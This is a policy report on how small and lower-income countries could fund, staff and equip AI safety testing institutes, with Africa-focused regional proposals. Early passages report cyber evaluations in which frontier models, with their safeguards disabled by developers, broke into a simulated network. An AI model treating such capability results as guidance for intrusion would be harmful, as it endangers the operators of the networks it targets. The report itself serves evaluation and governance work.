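The cost of a test depends heavily on the model. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that one attempt at the same test, with up to 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a ministry uses an expensive model, the institute still has to test that model, but it can first use a cheap one to find the bugs in a new test and pay for the expensive one only once the test works.

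Building the hardest tests costs much more than running them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, at a median cost of $168, less than a tenth of the computing bill for the 6,000-prompt test.

But experts had spent five months building the network, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). One specialist on the British institute's top ordinary salary would cost about £60,000 over that time, and several people probably worked on it. The institute had expected models to keep failing to get through the network for a while, but they succeeded the first time it tested them. It will now have to build something harder if it wants to tell the next strong models apart.

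The models also had their cyber safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation. An institute cannot always budget for such access. eesel AI's *GPT-5.6-Cyber pricing* explains that OpenAI has published no price for GPT-5.6-Cyber and gives it only to approved applicants. A lower-resource institute could easily afford $168 for a run on somebody else's network, but it would first need access to the network and the model.

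### Where the compute is and how to get some

In June 2025 the United States had 175 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and China had 47, according to the Centre for Society and Policy. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, had fewer than ten. The real gap is probably wider, because the ranking includes only machines whose owners submit results and so leaves out many of the data centres that AI companies have built.

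India has tried to narrow the computing gap by subsidising the rent of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The government announced over 18,000 of them in January 2025. By December the scheme had more than 38,000, according to the government's press office, PIB. Growth seems to have slowed since then, because *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026) still gave the same figure in August 2026.

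Private companies supply the chips, and the government pays up to 40% of some users' bills. An applicant registers on a website, proves its identity and submits a short proposal with a list of what it needs. A committee reviews large requests and all requests for a subsidy. Senior researchers get automatic approval for unsubsidized requests of up to 5,000 GPU-hours and 50 chips, if chips are available.

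This would suit a university team working for India's safety institute. Running the 405-billion-parameter model for 400 hours, or ten working weeks, takes 4,400 GPU-hours and would cost about $7,600 at the full price. A subsidy could save about $3,000, but the team would have to wait for the committee. A team advising a ministry on a purchase might do better to pay the full price.

It is unclear how much of the scheme's capacity goes to safety work. By November 2025 it had 194 users, including 62 researchers and academic institutions and 42 government bodies, but the published categories do not separate safety testing from other uses. The budget is a better guide to priorities. According to an official answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2025), it allocates ₹4,563 crore to compute, 223 times the amount for "Safe & Trusted AI". Moving 1% of the compute money to safety would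 more than triple the safety budget.

*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports that the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for the 237 subsidised projects by August 2026. That is less than a third of what Meta used to train one large model in 2024, but the average of about 39,000 hours per project is far more than most safety tests need. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that the suppliers are also likely to sell capacity to international companies. An institute in Nepal or Kenya might then be able to rent from them, though at commercial prices.

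Sahdev argues that India, which subsidises chips, should instead subsidise text and speech data in its hundreds of languages. Chips get cheaper every year without public money and wear out or become obsolete, while the language data will not be created without deliberate effort. This argument applies well to a safety institute, which can rent chips from many companies but can get a good set of health questions in Bhojpuri only if somebody writes it. The argument is weaker for tests of agents, because testers keep having to raise the token limit, which offsets some of the savings from cheaper chips.

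Countries can also get compute by using another country's public supercomputer. In October 2026, Finland offered to help South African researchers get time on LUMI, one of the fastest supercomputers in Europe. Van Rooyen (2026), in *A Finnish supercomputer could help close South Africa's AI computing gap*, connects the offer to a warning from South Africa's national research council, the CSIR, about the country's lack of AI computing power. Whitehead (2026), in *Finland Offers South African Researchers a Route to Lumi Supercomputer*, reports that the two countries had no agreement yet at the start of November.

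Each of LUMI's funders gets a share of its computing time, and Finland, which paid more, gets a larger share. Data Center Dynamics reports that Finland lets businesses use part of its share for free only if they publish their results as open source. If South African testers had to accept a similar rule, they could study open-weight models on LUMI but should keep private test questions off it. Supercomputers like LUMI also usually run jobs from a queue, which makes them poorly suited to urgent work, such as investigating a chatbot that is giving dangerous advice.

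Buying a permanent share of a supercomputer is expensive. The Czech Republic is paying €7.37 million towards LUMI-AI, a successor to LUMI with about ten times its AI performance, according to IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026). This may be good value for a country's universities, companies and weather service together, but a safety institute alone would not use enough of the machine to justify the cost.

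According to CSIR's *Retired supercomputers power Africa's problem-solver pipeline*, South Africa also sends parts of old machines from a national computing centre to partners in countries such as Ghana, Malawi and Madagascar, and the centre hopes to add Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Old scientific computers are unlikely to run a large language model well, but students could use them to learn how to manage a shared machine, a skill an institute would need before it spent money on AI chips.

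### Paying for the institute year after year

An institute can get money from the state, donors, companies or the organisations whose systems it tests. They differ in how long the money lasts and in how much influence comes with it:

| Source | How stable it is | Threat to independence | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| State budget | Can last for decades, but a new government can end it | Ministers may dislike results about their own projects | Salaries |
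| Donor grant | Usually lasts for one project | The donor chooses the subject | Training and new tests |
| Company gift or credits | The company can stop at any time | High if the institute tests that company or a rival | Practice and trial runs |
| Testing fees | Rise and fall with the number of systems | High if developers choose their own tester | Retests |

State money is the best basis for permanent posts, but a law establishing an institute doesn't guarantee it a budget. For two decades, the Office of Technology Assessment studied new technologies and advised the United States Congress on them. Like most safety institutes, it could not regulate. After the Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they stopped funding the office to cut spending, and it closed in September 1995. Congress has never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it still has a legal mandate.

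The office's critics complained that its studies took too long to be useful to legislators and repeated other agencies' work. Its defenders replied that it was cheap and that nobody else gave Congress such thorough advice. A safety institute can learn from both sides. An institute that gives a ministry test results a week before the ministry signs a contract will be harder for the government to do without than one that publishes a long annual report on AI risks.

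Grants are easier to win for a new project than for salaries. In 2024 the AI Security Institute offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on AI's wider effects on society, and it awarded 20 of them the following April. A grant of that size would pay ten people for about a year, assuming each cost $25,000, but the institute that hired them would then have to dismiss them or find a new donor. Spending the money on a benchmark, a secondment and some equipment would be safer, because all three remain useful after the grant ends.

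Company gifts can be very large but last only a short time. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a $1 billion programme to help organisations such as water utilities and community banks defend themselves against cyber-attacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* reports that it provides credits, model access, training and technical support over six months, and installs OpenAI's models in the systems of the organisations it helps. The programme starts in the United States and will reach partner countries later.

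A safety institute that took a similar gift would face the same problem more severely. Six months of free use could cover several large tests, but if the institute built its model judge around one company's product, it would have to pay full price or rebuild the judge when the credits ran out. It should disclose the gift publicly, refuse any condition on what it tests, and never use the credits to test the donor's own model when the result will decide a purchase.

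Fees could bring in steady money if the institute charged ministries instead of developers. If every ministry that buys an AI system had to set aside 2% of the price for an independent test, a $200,000 chatbot purchase would provide $4,000, enough for the computing and some of the marking in a 6,000-prompt test. Unlike a developer, a ministry has little reason to reward a lenient tester. But a small country may buy only a few such systems a year, and ministries may describe a chatbot as ordinary software to avoid the charge.

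In a poor country, it would be sensible for the state to pay at least the staff who write, run and mark tests, and for grants and fees to cover the rest. The institute should also try to stagger the end dates of its grants so that no single donor's decision closes it.

### A year's work for ten people

Suppose an institute has three evaluation engineers, three linguists, a statistician, a security specialist, a policy adviser and a director. After holidays, illness and the gaps when somebody leaves, each works about 200 days a year on the institute's tasks. The 2,000 days might go as follows:

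| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Full tests of three systems that ministries plan to buy | 750 |
| Retests after repairs and weekly checks of systems in use | 300 |
| Staff training, including a rerun of a published test | 200 |
| Checks on whether popular chatbots refuse harmful requests in local languages | 200 |
| Following research on severe risks and passing on warnings | 200 |
| Helping ministries write contracts for AI systems | 200 |
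| Management and publication | 150 |

Each full test takes 250 days: about 125 to write and check 6,000 prompts, 75 for marking, and 50 for the engineering, statistics and report. The institute's ten people could complete more than three tests if they used shorter ones with fewer prompts, and they should do so for systems that cannot seriously hurt anyone, such as a chatbot that gives library opening hours.

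The team should spend most of the first three months on training and on agreeing with ministries which systems to test. It could begin by rerunning the International Network's agent tasks in Kiswahili. The first full test could follow in the spring and the other two in the second half of the year, with retests in between.

Computing would be a small part of the budget. Running each full test once and repeating it twice after repairs costs about $16,000 for three systems. Another $5,000 pays for 500 attempts by agents, and $18,000 rents 11 chips for 400 hours at the international price. The total of $39,000 is less than a sixth of the $250,000 staff cost, which assumes $25,000 per person. If a donor offered this institute either a $300,000 set of chips or a year of staff salaries, it should take the salaries.

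The institute should leave the training of large models, simulated networks such as Zero Energy, and tests of models for chemical and biological weapons risks to others. This work needs rare specialists and strict security, and a larger institute's results are just as valid in lower-resource countries. Besides Inspect, the AI Security Institute offers two free tools, Transect and Inspect Scout, which help testers follow what an agent did without reading every line of its log.

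The person who follows severe risks can treat published results on closed models as an early warning. Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of the best closed ones after four to seven months. If a closed model that can break into a certain kind of network appears in January, criminals may be able to download an open-weight model that can do the same by August. The institute cautions that its finding may not hold for the latest and largest advances, so banks and hospitals should not count on having seven months.

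If thousands of nurses use a local company's fine-tuned model, the institute should test it, because no larger institute is likely to. This holds even if the institute has to rent chips and drop another test.

An institute could also lose half its funding in the middle of the year. It could then postpone the third full test and stop renting chips without much harm. It should cut the weekly checks and retests last, because patients would already be relying on the systems being checked.

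## National, regional and shared institutes

An institute with ten staff might cost $250,000 a year in salaries, which most governments could afford. Ten people who can do the work are harder to find. Kenya could probably recruit them, but Eswatini probably could not. A country like Eswatini can share an institute with its neighbours, join a looser network, or use other countries' results. The right choice depends on the task, because some work is far cheaper when countries do it together and some has to be done within each country.

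### Which work to share

Suppose *n* countries need the same piece of work, and a share *s* of it has to happen only once, whoever does it. Pooling then saves

*s* × (1 − 1/*n*)

of the total cost. A test of whether a frontier model can help someone break into a computer network hardly needs repeating in each country. If *s* is 0.9, ten countries save 81% by testing together.

A full test of a health chatbot in two languages takes about 250 working days. A shared team might write the code, the scoring rules and a first version of the questions, which would take perhaps 100 of those days. Each country would still have to translate and check the questions and mark the answers. The shared fraction of the work, *s*, is then 0.4, so ten countries would save 36% of the total working days, and the saving could not exceed 40% however many joined. Meetings and travel would reduce it further.

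| Work | Best level | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Shared | Each team needs the chips for only a few weeks a year |
| Negotiation with developers | Shared | A company can ignore one small customer more easily than ten |
| Tests for severe risks | Shared, or left to a larger institute abroad | Few specialists and strict security |
| Test methods and software | Shared | The same code works everywhere |
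| Tests in local languages | National, or shared with neighbours who speak the language | Native speakers have to write and mark them |
| Questions of law | National | Laws differ |
| Incident reports | National, on a common form | People complain to local clinics, courts and newspapers |
| Advice to ministries | National | The adviser has to hear about a purchase before the contract |

Negotiation is the most attractive function to pool. Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026) records a round table on safe AI in Africa at which Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, told African governments to stop competing with one another. He pointed out that companies want African customers, so governments can ask for safety benchmarks and audits in return. Joint bargaining should work for purchase contracts, but it would probably work less well for early access to unreleased models, where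 a developer also cares about competence and secrecy. The developer may see a team that reports to forty governments as riskier than a good team that reports to one.

Language differences, however, are a reason to have national institutes. At another event the same evening, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation explained that some African languages express "waters have broken", which can mean that a pregnant woman needs help quickly, with words that literally mean "thrown away water". A regional team could easily write a test of pregnancy advice without knowing this. But languages also cross borders. South Africa, where siSwati is an official language, could share one set of siSwati questions with Eswatini.

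Collecting reports of harm also requires local staff. Chinasa Okolo, a policy specialist at the United Nations, told the round table that searching for "Africa" in AI incident databases leads to material about African Americans. An official who relied on these databases might conclude that AI rarely goes wrong in Africa. Judging an incident takes local knowledge too. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts data protection laws in 36 of 54 African countries, so a chatbot that leaks a patient's file may break the law in one country but not in another.

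### The proposal for a continental institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, which Samuel Segun and 24 co-authors published in August 2025, proposes a single AI safety institute for the continent. It is the more ambitious of the two main African proposals. The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, study the risks in the region and develop policies to reduce them. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Universities and civil society groups would help it identify risks, and local task teams would work on particular problems, such as campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The institute would also represent African priorities internationally.

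The institute is one of five parts of the plan. The others are an approach to AI safety based on human rights, public education about AI, an early warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, and a yearly African Union forum on AI safety. The forum would have a mandate of at least ten years and negotiate with foreign technology companies on behalf of all member states. The plan doesn't specify a host, budget or staff size for the institute.

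To show the need for it, Segun and colleagues cite the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 138 countries. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation where Segun works, compiled the index. Its researchers looked for any activity on the "safety, accuracy and reliability" of AI in government policies, government actions and the work of non-government groups. They found some in 11 of the 41 African countries they assessed, or 27%. Africa had the lowest average score of any region.

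The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023, so it leaves out South Africa's first policy framework, Kenya's seat in the International Network and Eswatini's centre. The true number in late 2026 is probably higher than 11. But the test was also easy to pass. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three kinds, and its government policy was a passage in a digital masterplan calling for a future AI strategy that would ensure safety. A count of countries that had tested an AI system would have been much lower than 11. The index's publisher planned to release a second edition in July 2026.

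No government or African body appears to have set up the institute. The closest equivalent is a university project, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which the Global Center on AI Governance and the University of Cape Town won a multi-year grant to create, according to the center's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British Foreign Office fund it. The hub plans to train students in AI safety, so it could supply staff for a continental institute and perhaps become one. But it has no mandate from African governments, and a ministry in Lusaka has no right to request a test from it.

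### A working group, then a task force

The earlier proposal, by Joanna Wiaterek and colleagues, dates from May 2025 and is more gradual. Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu also co-wrote the later paper, so the two plans are hardly in competition.

The first step is a temporary working group of African experts. The Africa AI Council, a new advisory body for the continent, would convene it, but the group would be independent enough to work with others. It would draft a common African position on AI risks, advise the Council and represent it at international meetings. The group would need little money because the experts already exist, and it could start at once.

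The group would then prepare for a permanent regional task force. The task force would check that AI models used in Africa meet safety standards, produce the research on local risks that governments lack, and help countries form their own safety units and write their own benchmarks. As those units matured, it would do less testing and become a forum where they compare methods. This is sensible, because a regional body that expects to hand over work has less reason to hold on to it. Since few organisations shrink voluntarily, it would still be wise to put in writing when the handover happens.

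Wiaterek and colleagues leave open who should host the task force, how independent and how close to policymakers it should be, and how it would recruit. They suggest building on existing groups such as the ILINA Program in Nairobi and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg.

Their main argument for starting regionally is speed. Recent advice allows 12 to 24 months or more for setting up national AI governance, and they think a regional task force could act sooner, though that depended on the Council.

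### What became of the Africa AI Council

The Council is a project of Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 African countries that promotes digital development. In February 2025, TechAfrica News (2025) reported that Smart Africa would present the Council's 15 members at a summit in Kigali. The summit endorsed the Council in April, but the members were not named until November, in the press release *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (allAfrica, 2025). They first met in person around the start of March 2026, alongside a mobile phone trade fair in Barcelona. *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting* (Wolfenden, 2026) reports progress on coordinating policy, building capacity and forming partnerships, but in very general terms.

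By December 2026 the Council had six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. None is named for safety, although the governance group could take it on. On 1 December Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched an "AI Leaders Collective" to help these groups. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), officials, researchers and company leaders will work in short sprints, each on one question from a working group. The format would suit a question such as how to test a health chatbot before buying it. Smart Africa has not given dates for the first sprints.

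Nineteen months after Wiaterek and colleagues made their proposal, the Council seems to have created neither the expert group nor the task force. A country that had begun work on its own unit in May 2025 could have finished within the shorter of their two timetables.

The Council's membership is another problem. Seven members are ministers, from Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The eight independent members include senior managers from Google, Microsoft and the telephone company Orange, the Gates Foundation's director for Africa, and two specialists in African language technology. The Council is a reasonable group to ask about investment, but a task force under it would be in an awkward position if it had to publish a bad result about a Google or Microsoft model. If the Council sets one up, the company members should have no say over its budget, choice of tests or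 reports.

### Networks without a central office

Some researchers are working together without waiting for governments. On 20 February 2026, during the AI summit in India, five organisations launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil, and International Innovation Corps. Other research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined them.

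Urvashi Aneja, who runs Digital Futures Lab, gave the reason for it at the launch. Many countries in the global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon, and independent groups there see failures that laboratory tests miss. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), the members planned five projects for the first year:

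- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of the ways AI harms women, for use in incident reports
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
- tests of whether AI tools help doctors and nurses

All five projects would be useful to a small institute, especially the purchasing guidance. Microsoft promised to invest in infrastructure and share data, but Digital Watch's account of the launch mentions no budget. None of the projects seems to have published a finished product by early December, though more than two months of the first year remained. The network is a group of research organisations, so it can't commit a government to anything.

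The United Nations supports a different kind of network, the AI Capacity Development Network, which was launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026 and links AI centres on four continents. One founding member is a centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology near Nairobi, which signed the agreement for itself and for the office of Kenya's technology envoy. JKUAT (2026) lists training, shared computing power, datasets, collections of models and help with policy among the areas of cooperation. Safety testing is not on the list, though it might fit under "responsible and ethical AI implementation".

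The UN-backed network runs on in-kind contributions from universities, governments and companies, such as a course or computing time. It therefore takes little money to start, but members offer what they have to spare. A university that already has a course on building models will find it easier to share that than to write one on testing them. So far, the network's main visible result is the signed agreement.

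Neighbouring countries are also beginning to work together. *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the six countries adopted a common framework for governing AI in July 2026. The advocacy group Niyel led the work. In East Africa, ministers are considering a draft regional AI strategy, according to *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026). Neither group is a testing body, but groups like these may be better places to start one than the whole continent because their members share languages. Kenya and Tanzania can both use a good set of Kiswahili health questions, while Chad and Zimbabwe, which both have ministers on the Africa AI Council, have much less in common.

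### What the smallest countries could do

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argue that developing countries differ too much for any single approach. They sort them into four types by what they can do and what they want:

| Type | Examples | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Most African countries | Use AI to improve farming, health and schools |
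| Rule-balancing | Southeast Asia | Keep regional rules flexible |
| Sovereignty-shaping | India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia | Gain influence over the rules |
| External-embedding | Pacific and Caribbean islands | Get rules and support from outside |

The differences between countries are large, with about 296 data centres in India and three in Rwanda by Cai and Guan's count. They acknowledge that they sorted countries into types partly by judgement, and the types are broad. Nigeria and Rwanda are both "development-first", although Nigeria has more than 230 million people and could staff a national institute far more easily. If anything, this variation within a type strengthens their argument against one design for all countries.

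They expect developing countries to cooperate on particular problems, such as affordable computing or local-language data, rather than form a single bloc. An institute could grow out of this cooperation. Six countries might share tests of health chatbots, and a different six might buy computing time together.

Cai and Guan propose three phases for the smallest and poorest states. A country would start with basic data protection, open purchasing rules, risk assessments for the most important uses of AI, and training for officials. It would then build datasets in its own languages, share regulatory tools with its region, and set up "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision. It would take on model evaluation and the control of high-risk systems only in the last phase. They want everything a small state adopts to be "usable, maintainable, and exitable", so that local staff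 can keep it running and the government can change supplier.

Starting with purchasing makes sense because even a country with no testers signs contracts. But leaving evaluation until last is harder to justify if it means waiting years to check a chatbot that patients already use. An official in Fiji could begin with a cheap test that uses another country's questions.

Cai and Guan's other proposals would make such borrowing easier. They want neighbouring countries to recognise one another's test results in health, education, farming and climate, digital identity and cross-border payments. If Kenya had tested a Kiswahili chatbot, Tanzania would not have to start again, but it should still run a short test of its own, perhaps 100 questions on Tanzanian clinics, medicines and usage, because the chatbot could give Tanzanians Kenya's emergency number. Cai and Guan also propose joint purchasing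 of cloud services and models, and a training programme that would put roughly three to five certified technical staff in each of the least developed countries within three years. With forty-odd such countries, this would take about 200 people at most, which seems achievable.

Their plan for shared computing is much more expensive. They want at least one centre in each region with 10,000 or more high-end chips, and cheap computing time for the poorest countries. At $20,000 to $30,000 a chip, the first 10,000 chips for each centre would cost $200 million to $300 million, not counting the building or electricity. A safety team needs only about 11 such chips to run a very large model. The African Compute Initiative is much closer to that need. The University of Cape Town announced it at the February round table as a way to share chips and cloud services with other African universities.

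### Why pooling is difficult

The country that hosts a shared institute gets the jobs, the visitors and the easiest access to the staff. Cape Town, Nairobi and Kigali could all host one. Cape Town has the hub and its funding, Nairobi has Kenya's link to the International Network, and Kigali has a close connection to Smart Africa. But English-speaking researchers lead much of the work on AI in Africa, and a French- or Portuguese-speaking country might reasonably expect to wait a long time for its tests. One remedy is to put the office in one country and spread the testers across the others, where they would also be closer to native speakers.

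A shared team of 20 at $25,000 each would cost $500,000 a year, or $62,500 for each of the East African Community's eight members. The same contribution would pay for two and a half testers at home, whom a member's own ministers could call directly. If two members stopped paying, the shared team would lose five posts. A regional body might also have to offer international salaries, which would raise the cost considerably.

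Donors could pay instead, but African work on AI safety already depends heavily on a few of them. The same Canadian and British agencies fund the Cape Town hub, the Global Index and the center's observatory on responsible AI, so a budget cut in either country could affect all three.

Members with more people, money and experts will also tend to choose the tests. Cai and Guan warn that India, Brazil and the Gulf states can speak up for poorer countries while pursuing their own industrial interests, and are "not necessarily faithful agents" of the rest. Something similar could happen within Africa. The continent has more than 2,000 documented languages, and even the Masakhane African Languages Hub works on only about 50. Segun and colleagues' benchmarks in 25 languages would be a big improvement, but they would probably favour Hausa and Kiswahili over siSwati. A fixed rule would protect small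 members better than relying on goodwill. For example, each country could choose one test a year, regardless of how much it pays.

Agreement also takes time, as the Council's first two years show. If a ministry has to sign a contract for a chatbot in March and the members don't approve the year's tests until June, the ministry will buy it untested. A regional institute should therefore keep perhaps a third of its staff time free for urgent requests, and its director should be able to accept them without a vote.

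The most serious difficulty with a regional institute is that it would draw trained staff away from national ministries. Suppose eight countries have five trained testers each. A regional institute that hired 15 of the 40 would take more than a third of them, and probably the best. The ministries would get better reports but have fewer people who could understand them. However, some of those 15 might otherwise have left for London or San Francisco, and a tester in Nairobi can still help the government in Kampala. Two-year secondments, with a guaranteed post at home afterwards, would let the institute employ good testers without permanently taking them from their own countries.

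Loose networks can also take up staff time, though less visibly. On 20 February Thigo spoke at the launch of the Global South network, scheduled for 5 to 6 p.m., and then at the African round table, from 6 to 7 p.m. The 13-person Global Center on AI Governance helps run the Global South network and the Cape Town hub, and is the secretariat of a network of African and Asian policymakers. According to Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, another new body, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, will advise governments on AI rules and local languages. It is separate from Smart Africa's similarly named Council. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre in Madras is a founder of the Global South network, warned at its launch that too many such networks were starting at once and said they should coordinate. A small country might do best to join one or two and, after a year, ask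 each for a test or tool that its own staff have used.

### When the alternative is no institute

Supporters of pooling can accept these difficulties and still argue that most countries could not staff an institute alone. Wiaterek and colleagues doubt that African countries can respond quickly enough on their own. A country with one or two people who can test a model may have no institute this decade other than a regional one, even if that institute is slow and based in another capital.

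This reply is strong for Eswatini but weaker for Nigeria or South Africa, which could run their own institutes and would mainly lend their experts to other countries. They would still gain from shared methods and joint negotiation, but they may want more in return, such as the right to host the office, which would bring back the problem of unequal influence.

Even the smallest country needs some staff of its own, because a regional report is useless if nobody in the ministry reads it before a contract is signed. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* similarly argues that global agreements on AI will achieve little without regional frameworks and strong national institutions. Three people might be enough: one to advise ministries, one to write and check questions in local languages, and one to run short tests and collect reports of harm. Eight countries with three people each and a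 shared team of eight would need 32 staff, compared with 80 for eight separate institutes of ten.

Without waiting for a continental body, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could agree by letter to share Kiswahili test questions, mark some of one another's answers and tell each other when a chatbot fails. If that worked for a year, they would have a much better idea of whether a joint office was worth paying for.
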